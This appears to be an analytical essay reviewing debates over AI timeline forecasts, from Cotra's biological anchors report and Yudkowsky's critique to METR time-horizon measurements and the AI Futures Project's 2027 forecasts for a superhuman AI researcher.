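Hobbhahn forecast that transformative AI would most likely arrive between 2025 and 2040. He gave later dates more weight than he had calculated, to allow for wars, pandemics and other disruptions that were not in the model. Using wider ranges for the inputs would have spread Cotra's forecast in both directions, but it would have raised the chance of early dates in particular, because she had set the rate of algorithmic progress close to the slow end of her evidence.

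## Whether biological anchors can date AI at all

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that no choice of inputs would make Cotra's method work, so correcting her underestimate of algorithmic progress would not be enough. In his dialogue, a fictional version of himself rejects Moravec's forecast from 1988, an anonymous one from about 2006 based on the computation done by evolution, and then Cotra's. Each later forecaster thinks the previous one measured the wrong biological quantity. Yudkowsky thinks all three share a deeper mistake, and he gives several reasons, some much better than others.

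### What a given level of knowledge requires

According to Yudkowsky, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one with that knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but they have no comparable graph of knowledge and don't know how much computing power a given level of it would require.

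He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Suppose the law is true and the smartest person has an IQ of 190. If destroying the world currently takes an IQ of 200, the danger begins in 15 years, but if it takes 230, the danger begins in 60. Predicting the date therefore requires knowing the starting level as well as the rate.

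Cotra did estimate the starting level from her anchors, so the objection is that those estimates are worthless. Karnofsky replied that they are still useful for bounding the date. They describe one expensive route to transformative AI, training a brain-sized model by methods close to current ones. By the time a project can afford that route, somebody has probably taken it or found a cheaper one. Cotra had made the same argument and applied it even to AI that doesn't descend from modern machine learning.

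Suppose there is a 50% chance that the expensive route will be affordable by 2050, and an independent 30% chance that someone will have found a cheaper one by then. If the expensive route is sure to work, the chance of transformative AI by 2050 is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 65%, so 50% was too low. But if the expensive route has only a 60% chance of working, the chance falls to 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%. Whether 50% is a lower bound therefore depends on how likely the expensive route is to work.

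Yudkowsky thought the GPT design probably wouldn't lead to AGI. Karnofsky thought that something not too far from it probably would, given decades of improvement. In the dialogue, the character representing Open Philanthropy points out that Yudkowsky can't easily say both that this route would fail and that Cotra's date is predictably too late. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in this and separates the claims. He now says that the biological estimate tells us very little about the date, and that he expects AGI sooner for unrelated reasons.

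Karnofsky's defence has a similar problem. An upper limit on AI's arrival date should be later than one's best guess, but Cotra treated her result as a "rough central estimate" because she also expected obstacles that the model left out. Karnofsky's own median was about 2060, later than the supposed soft upper limit. He said he tends to shift such forecasts later because dramatic claims carry a burden of proof. That is reasonable, but it means neither of them used the model only as a bound.

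### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky argues that forecasting AGI from the brain's computation is no better than forecasting it from the brain's energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which engineers could supply 20 watts to a computer. We can see that the energy comparison is absurd because we know how the body turns food into nerve signals and how a chip uses current. We don't know how a brain uses its computation or how the first AGI will use its own, and he thinks the comparison of computation sounds sensible only because of this ignorance.

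There is good reason to forecast compute, though, because more training compute has improved models fairly regularly, whereas more electricity doesn't make a program more capable. Alexander found Cotra's approach deeply unintuitive in 2020, but later concluded in Astral Codex Ten that it had held up, because the improvement since then had come from compute and better use of it.

*Biological Anchors* describes a problem with assuming that the brain's computation marks the point at which AI becomes transformative. In it, Alexander imagines a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and concludes that ships will do so too once they are as big as the moon.

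However, an error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would have a limited effect on the forecast. If the estimate were 100 times too low, Cotra's neural network estimates of training compute would rise by 3.6 orders of magnitude. This would delay the date by about nine years at the growth in effective compute that she assumed, or by three and a half years at the measured rate. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger if the comparison with the brain is meaningless, because the error could then be any size.

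### Hardware and ideas

Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on compute without relying on comparisons with the brain. In a comment under Yudkowsky's dialogue, he wrote that progress in AI depends on computing power, researchers' work and time. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few, so he gave compute "pride of place" in forecasting. More compute also improves software, because researchers can run more experiments.

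Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that a constant number of researchers still produces new ideas every year, so algorithms could improve enormously even if the research workforce grew slowly. Shulman answered that experiments running old and new software on old and new hardware could separate the contributions of software and hardware, and that the results tended to show a larger contribution from hardware.

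The chess program Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. Paul Christiano estimated that modern algorithms could have won that tournament with about a fiftieth of the computation. Modern hardware would have cut the cost far more than a thousandfold. A fiftyfold gain over 20 years means that the computation required halved about every three and a half years, which is slower than Cotra assumed for AI.

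But the comparison reverses if the target is the standard of play in 2015. Christiano noted that the old algorithms basically can't reach it, however much hardware they have. Kosoy similarly asked whether more computing power could make an early chatbot like Eliza as good as GPT-3, or an older game-playing method as good as AlphaGo.

Mark Xu suggested a way to reconcile the two views. In his account, each algorithm makes good use of extra compute up to some point, and new algorithms mainly raise that point. Performance then improves smoothly with hardware, but only because researchers keep finding new algorithms in time. Kosoy doubted that the same smooth relation would continue across very different algorithms. She also pointed out that such a relation wouldn't justify Cotra's neural network anchors, because if current algorithms stopped improving with scale, their successors might need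 a completely different amount of compute.

Later research supports parts of both positions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few scale-dependent changes may account for much of the efficiency gain. Those changes needed more hardware, as Shulman would expect, but the hardware would have achieved less without them. Shulman's argument justifies spending more effort on forecasting compute than on forecasting ideas, but it doesn't show how much compute is enough.

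### New methods

Yudkowsky also expected a better method to replace the expensive one before anyone could afford it. When Moravec published his book in 1988, most AI programs didn't have a long training phase. A programmer wrote a chess program, perhaps adjusted a few values, and ran it. Even in 2007, the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, combined 107 separate models, because there was no standard way to improve a single model by giving it much more computation. Moravec couldn't have known that training would become the main cost, and Yudkowsky thought forecasters in 2020 couldn't foresee the next change either.

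Cotra answered that her rate of algorithmic progress already accounted for better methods. Yudkowsky tested this by applying the rate to the past. It implied that AI had become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so the methods of 2006 should have matched the AI of 2021 when given 50 times the compute. He found this implausible because nobody in 2006 could train networks with many layers well.

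Alexander replied in *Biological Anchors* that a new method always does something that was already possible, but with less computation. A program could in principle play Go by searching every possible continuation, although this would take far more computation than exists in the world. The step from that program to AlphaGo counts as algorithmic progress, but no halving time based on earlier programs would have predicted its size. Alexander shows that new methods fit into Cotra's model, but not that anyone could forecast them.

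Karnofsky agreed that AI might change dramatically before it became transformative, but he wouldn't bet on it. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and he suspected that methods had changed more often before then because they weren't working well. So far he has been closer to the truth, since no new method had replaced deep learning by February 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten.

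However, Yudkowsky had also said that a fairly small change within deep learning would upset the calculation if it cut the compute required by more than half in two years. His example was an improved version of mixture-of-experts, a technique that divides a model into smaller networks. Measured compute requirements have since halved about every eight months. Cotra's forecast therefore failed partly for a reason he had described, although he hadn't predicted the rate and had mostly expected bigger changes.

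### Whether GPT levelled off

Yudkowsky made one prediction specific enough to test. He suspected that if someone enlarged "the exact GPT architecture" to the size of a brain and trained it with the techniques of the time, it would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, and would behave as he expected GPT-4 to, "but not much better".

Nobody has trained a GPT model that large, so the exact claim remains untested. But the evidence so far goes against the expectation behind it. The 2026 article in Astral Codex Ten reports that the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, have mostly held. It also reports that AI systems had moved from tasks that take people seconds to tasks that take hours, and were close to handling tasks that take a full day.

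Some of that improvement came from reinforcement learning and from having models reason longer before they answer. The newer models are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent, but they don't follow the GPT-3 recipe. Their success is strong evidence for Karnofsky's claim that something not too far from GPT would work, and weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's claim about GPT itself.

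A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* took the release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as a sign that AI companies could innovate when existing methods gave diminishing returns. If that is what happened, enlarging models of the older design may have been helping less, and companies then found another way forward, as Yudkowsky would have expected.

People still disagree about whether this was the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. Alexander considers it relevant but too small to count as a new paradigm. In a reply on LessWrong, another writer says it was exactly the kind Yudkowsky meant, because it changed how compute turns into results. By his estimate, GPT-5 used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. One commenter there defended Cotra, arguing that long reasoning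 soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

I count longer reasoning as an addition to deep learning, since it makes better use of a model that developers have already trained at great expense. But Cotra's model measured only training compute, so it couldn't represent gains from using more compute on each answer.

### Thirty years

The best-known part of Yudkowsky's critique is Platt's law, the writer Charles Platt's observation that people always forecast strong AI to be about thirty years away. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky says he is too tired to read Cotra's report closely and asks whether it happens to put AGI about thirty years away. Her median forecast in 2020 was about 2050.

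Matthew Barnett drew the line that Platt's law implies on a graph of past predictions collected by AI Impacts. He thought the fit was good enough for a law that was half a joke. Karnofsky disagreed. He argued that people who judge a graph by eye tend to ignore outliers, and he expected a fitted line to give longer forecasts. Barnett agreed that this was worth checking.

Both readings can be right. If nine people forecast AI in 30 years and one forecasts it in 200, the median is 30 years but the average is 47. The usual way of fitting a line gives a lot of weight to an outlier like this.

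The table lists six forecasts that come up in the dispute.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Date forecast | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | About 2028 | 40 |
| Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer | 1993 | 2023 | 30 |
| Yudkowsky, as a teenager | 1999 | 2020 | 21 |
| Cotra | 2020 | 2050 | 30 |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | 2060 | 39 |
| Cotra | 2022 | 2040 | 18 |

The six forecasts average almost exactly 30 years but range from 18 to 40. Using Yudkowsky's date of 2010 for Moravec lowers the average to 27. Six forecasts chosen this way can't establish a law, but they fit Karnofsky's looser version, that people have long tended to put AI a few decades away.

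Such a pattern is suspicious because the predicted date keeps moving into the future. Open Philanthropy's character replies that Cotra's method would also have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years. If so, someone who used it in 1990 would have forecast AI in 60 years, which breaks Platt's law. Cotra's later revision doesn't fit the law either, since her date moved ten years closer while only two years passed.

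Karnofsky added that a resemblance to Moravec was nothing to be ashamed of. In 1988 most people thought human-level AI was too remote to consider, and Karnofsky found Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 impressive by comparison. But if AI arrives in 2060, Karnofsky's median, Moravec was at least 40 years too early. The forecast deserves more credit if AI arrives in the 2030s, and more still if Moravec meant about 2028. Even then, an accurate date wouldn't vindicate his reasoning, which left out the compute needed for training.

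### Choosing the inputs

When the character representing Open Philanthropy mentions a halving time for algorithms, Yudkowsky replies that he had been wondering which adjustable numbers let the model produce thirty years so exactly. A LessWrong commenter later made a version of this charge that doesn't require dishonesty, arguing that an institution can commission a 169-page report and choose someone who will sincerely reach a conclusion that doesn't shock it.

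Alexander was also uneasy about the result. He noted in *Biological Anchors* that the estimates of required compute spanned 17 orders of magnitude, yet four of the six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050. The median forecast on the website Metaculus was 2052, and a survey of AI experts gave 2062. When he changed the weights, the spending limit, economic growth and both halving times, the model's median moved only to about 2065.

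The forecast looks stable partly because some of his changes cancelled out. Faster algorithmic progress brought the date closer, while slower price declines and a tenfold cut in the spending limit delayed it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project recalled changing each input to the value he thought most accurate and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why people didn't admit that their intuition came first, if the same method could give them either 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that, as he remembered it, working through the model had changed his intuitions, but he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

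Cotra's choices didn't all move her forecast toward a respectable date. She assumed slower algorithmic progress, which made the forecast date later. But she assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, although halving had recently taken three or four, and this made the date earlier. She published her reasons and a spreadsheet, so others could find the error in her estimate of algorithmic progress.

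None of this rules out an unconscious preference for a moderate answer, but checking the inputs has been more productive than guessing at motives. A reader of Astral Codex Ten came to think that the biases had favoured later dates, but added that judging forecasts by people's supposed motives is easy to justify and misleading in practice.

### The median date

Nobody can show that the forecast date is wrong until transformative AI arrives, but most people in the dispute now think the date was too late. Alexander no longer finds a median in the 2050s plausible and says current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

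Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, if current opinion is right. It is harder to say how much better he did, because he refused to name a year and said only that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050". He had also offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Alexander credits him with a sound argument for an earlier date, which doesn't use biology: either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better before 2050.

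### The reasoning

In 2026, Alexander held that Cotra had the right method and one badly wrong input. The LessWrong reply rejects this. Its writer accepts that people can often estimate an unfamiliar quantity by multiplying rough guesses. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the result is typically wrong by a factor of about five. But multiplying guesses works only if they have some connection to the facts, and he thinks Cotra's anchors had none.

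His main evidence is the evolution anchor, which almost entirely counts computation in the nervous systems of worms. He compares Cotra to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth but allows a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance that aliens will share their technology. Even if the two extremes cancelled out, a prime minister would stop trusting the economist. The comparison is unfair to Cotra's forecast, since removing the evolution anchor changes her median by only about three years. It is a better criticism of how she chose the anchors.

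Cotra's method also tolerates much larger errors than his example suggests. If five inputs to the compute requirement are each wrong by a factor of 100, the result is typically wrong by about four and a half orders of magnitude. That shifts the date by 11 years at the growth rate Cotra assumed, and by a little over four years at the measured rate. The method loses this tolerance if no amount of compute would be enough with methods like the current ones, but progress since 2020 has made that much less likely, which supports Alexander.

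But it doesn't support the biological part of the method. When John Crox lowered the compute requirement in his update, he relied on what AI systems could already do, not on the brain. The useful part of Cotra's reasoning was her comparison of growing compute with a fixed requirement. Yudkowsky was right that the requirement couldn't be estimated from the brain with any precision, but wrong to reject the whole calculation.

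Some of Yudkowsky's supporters now say the faults were obvious all along. One LessWrong commenter replied that readers should credit predictions made in advance and ignore later claims that the answer was obvious. By that standard, Yudkowsky deserves credit for his criticism of the date, but his expectation about GPT counts against him.

### The report's use to decision-makers

Yudkowsky has since said that Open Philanthropy relied on Cotra's estimate and promoted it to others. He wouldn't have objected if the foundation had labelled it as obviously wrong but perhaps worth building on. According to the LessWrong reply, the estimate probably made policy worse. Another commenter recalls that in 2020 many people concerned with AI risk expected capable AI even later than Cotra did, and that her report moved them in the right direction by arguing against dates after 2100.

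Karnofsky intended the model mainly for people who thought transformative AI was nowhere close. He said it gave people with other reasons for expecting AI soon no strong reason to change their minds. A single median date doesn't convey that restriction, and some people treated 2050 as the figure everyone should adjust toward.

One alternative is to publish no date. A commenter on the LessWrong reply once had to estimate the future market for carbon fibre in cars, and found that reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than 1,000. He told his employers this and gave them a chart of possible developments, with advice on how to respond to each. A foundation could have prepared for AI in the same way, although it would still have needed some idea of how likely the early scenarios were.

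The usefulness of Cotra's forecast depended on the decision. Her 17% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was high enough to justify starting work on its risks, and a more accurate forecast would have supported the same choice. But her forecast was a poor guide to how long that work could take. It implied about a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive before the end of a ten-year safety project begun in 2021. With Kokotajlo's median of 2030, the chance was more than half.

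## Forecasts that replaced the brain as the yardstick

Later forecasters kept Cotra's comparison between growing compute and a fixed requirement. They first added AI's ability to speed up AI research, which her 2020 model had largely left out. Some of them later stopped basing the requirement on biology.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model and GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and the wider economy, both made the first change. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), both set the training compute required for AGI by the same method as Bio Anchors, then split AI research into tasks that AI gradually takes over. As AI does more of the tasks, algorithms improve faster, and the resulting better AI can do still more. If the requirement is six orders of magnitude away and effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, AI reaches it in six years without this feedback. If AI doubles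 the pace for the second half of the distance, reaching it takes four and a half years. The saving is smaller if AI speeds up only algorithms, not the supply of chips.

The AI Futures Project published its own model in December 2025. It also tracks effective compute and includes the feedback, but it estimates the requirement from what existing AI models can do rather than from the brain's computation. The original version was based on estimates of how quickly METR's time horizon was growing and how long a horizon would be enough.

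### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its current method, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of them and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. A task that took one person an hour and another four hours therefore counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that relates a task's length to the agent's chance of completing it. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

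Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about four. If we take 16 hours as exact, the curve through those two points is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + t ÷ 16)

where t is the task's length in hours. The model would complete a one-hour task 94% of the time and a 40-hour task 29% of the time. It would reach 99% only on tasks of up to ten minutes, though METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more short tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work, and this curve supports him.

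A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. It doesn't mean that AI can do everything a person does in two working days, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. The people METR times also know less about the task than someone who does that work every day, so they probably take longer. METR expects horizons in different kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

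The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon doubled about every 4.7 months if measured from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, or about every 3.4 months if measured from o1. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the newer trend was much faster.

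Cotra now works at METR and uses its measure for her short-term forecasts. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and she conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

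### Time horizon and effective horizon length

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a finished model can do. It is easy to confuse with Cotra's effective horizon length, which is about how much data each piece of feedback takes during training. A model trained with an effective horizon of about a second may still learn to write a program that would take a person an hour.

In a 2026 article, Alexander uses METR's results to rule out the "seconds" anchor, the version of Bio Anchors in which feedback within seconds is enough to train transformative AI, presumably because models can already do tasks lasting hours and haven't transformed the world. But those results don't show that the models needed hours of experience for each piece of feedback. Models trained largely on next-word prediction can do these long tasks, which if anything favors the short-horizon view.

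A better test is whether anyone has used as much compute as the anchor requires. Cotra's median estimate for the short-horizon anchor was 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If effective compute has grown by a factor of 10.7 a year since GPT-3, it was about 10³⁰ FLOP in late 2026 and will reach 10³¹ in late 2027. The anchor could therefore still be right.

Training with a horizon of exactly one second would take about 30 times less compute than training with the anchor's median horizon of 32 seconds, or between 3 × 10²⁹ and 10³⁰ FLOP depending on how we round Cotra's figures. The largest models may have just reached that amount. They have not transformed the economy, which is some evidence against this extreme version of the anchor, but the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

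### From two days to a month

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. At four months per doubling, AI would reach a one-month horizon about 14 months after Mythos Preview, or around the middle of 2027. The table adds a newer starting point and a stricter success rate.

| Starting horizon | Target | Doublings | Months per doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50%, April 2026 | One month | 3.4 | 4 | Mid-2027 |
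| 40 hours at 50%, September 2026 | One month | 2.1 | 3.6 | Spring 2027 |
| 4 hours at 80%, April 2026 | One month | 5.4 | 4 | Early 2028 |
| 4 hours at 80%, April 2026 | One year (2,000 hours) | 9 | 4 | Spring 2029 |

The 40-hour figure comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do tasks about a working week long and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. This is third-hand, but it fits the earlier trend and would put 2026 at about the 80th percentile of Cotra's forecast.

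Measurement error alone could change these dates by more than a year. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings, because the model could do most of the tasks METR had. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then used. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help if the estimates of how long people would take are accurate.

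The trend could also slow. The post *METR Time Horizons* argues that reinforcement learning has driven the recent growth and that the pace will drop once it takes up a sizeable share of companies' compute. If reinforcement learning started at 1% of a company's training compute and grew tenfold each year, after two years it would match all the training compute the company started with, and it could then grow little faster than the total. If the doubling time returned to seven months, going from a time horizon of 16 hours to one of a month would take 24 months instead of 14. AI that sped up its own development would make the date earlier.

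Nathan Witkin's more basic objection, in *Against the METR graph*, is that the tasks are unrealistic and METR timed a small, biased sample of people, so the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. If the people were ten times slower than real experts, every horizon would be ten times too long. The doubling time wouldn't change, but each forecast date would be 3.3 doublings later, or about 13 months. Unrealistic tasks are harder to correct for, because AI might improve more slowly on the work that METR leaves out.

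### Tasks inside AI companies

In *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, OpenAI estimates how often its agents succeed at tasks from its own research. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

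In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that METR's graph greatly exaggerates what AI can do in practice. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes on OpenAI's tasks and nine minutes on Google's. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than METR's trend predicts.

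Naam's argument about growth holds for the 80% horizon but looks weaker for the 50% horizon. If we treat OpenAI's two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long and draw a logistic curve through each month's pair of results, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, which isn't far from METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. A curve through two points is crude, and since every measured success rate is below 50%, the 80% figures are an extrapolation. But the pattern is plausible if agents can now finish some quite long tasks while still failing many short ones.

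METR's November update points to another weakness in forecasts that extend the time horizon to a whole research project. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because nobody can check the answers automatically. Such forecasts assume that this kind of judgement will improve as fast as coding, or that AI research needs little of it.

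### From a horizon to an automated researcher

The AI Futures Model's original milestone was the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. It led him to cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone makes the forecast about six months earlier.

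The requirement was still a matter of judgement, as it had been in Bio Anchors. In August the AI Futures Project admitted that it was unclear what time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. It added two other methods, based on the leading AI company's revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the company's programmers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and expected an automated coder at an uplift of about 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

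This requirement is easier to picture than a one-year time horizon, but present uplift is hard to measure. An earlier METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 would lengthen the 21 months to 33. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. But he had guessed the inputs to all of them, and the group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased toward its existing views.

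The forecasts moved much further in November, after METR published a report on Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes the report's main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of about 1.7.

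Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. They now focus on the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The table gives the dates they got from several methods.

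| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in uplift per point on Epoch's index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model | During 2027 |
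| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks because several depend on Anthropic's data. The METR report, which influenced the authors most, is also hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and might overstate the improvement. METR was confident that faster growth in compute didn't explain the acceleration, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

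A model that gave the present situation less than a 4% chance was probably wrong about something important. The authors had only preliminary explanations, and keeping only the runs that match the new estimate doesn't fix a mistake in the model's structure. Moving the forecast earlier is reasonable, but their confidence in a particular year seems too high. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also welcomes the shift but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

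### 2027 and 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median forecast of 2050 for AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). This is later than 2027 partly because the milestones differ. A superhuman AI researcher only has to do AI research, whereas the panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

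The AI Futures Project has a closer equivalent, top-expert-dominating AI, which must be better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is at least as demanding as the panel's definition, yet Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Comparing similar milestones therefore narrows the gap by perhaps a year or two, leaving more than 20 years.

Other differences in the questions don't explain the gap either. The panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median panellist gave an 80% chance. The panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about 40% (half of 80%), which makes the disagreement larger. The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A long government pause could account for many years of the gap, but only if the panel considered one very likely. The panel also answered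 in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic. Most of the gap seems to come from disagreement about whether rapid progress on checkable tasks will soon extend to everything else.

### What Kokotajlo's forecasts owe to Cotra

People disagree about whether Kokotajlo's forecasts derive from Cotra's framework. If they do, Bio Anchors deserves some credit for the method behind the best-known current forecasts. Kokotajlo's own group supports the view that they do, presenting the AI Futures Model as the latest version of an approach that runs from Moravec through Cotra to Davidson and GATE. He had also reached his median of about 2030 by putting his own inputs into Cotra's model.

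However, the group no longer bases its forecasts on the brain's computation. If Carlsmith's estimate of that computation turned out to be far too low, Cotra's date would become years later, but Kokotajlo's wouldn't change. The simple uplift calculation doesn't even use effective compute. The group keeps only Cotra's practice of extending a measured trend until it reaches a threshold and her way of counting better algorithms as extra compute. Kokotajlo's current dates come from the performance of recent models, so their accuracy will provide little evidence about whether the brain was a good guide.
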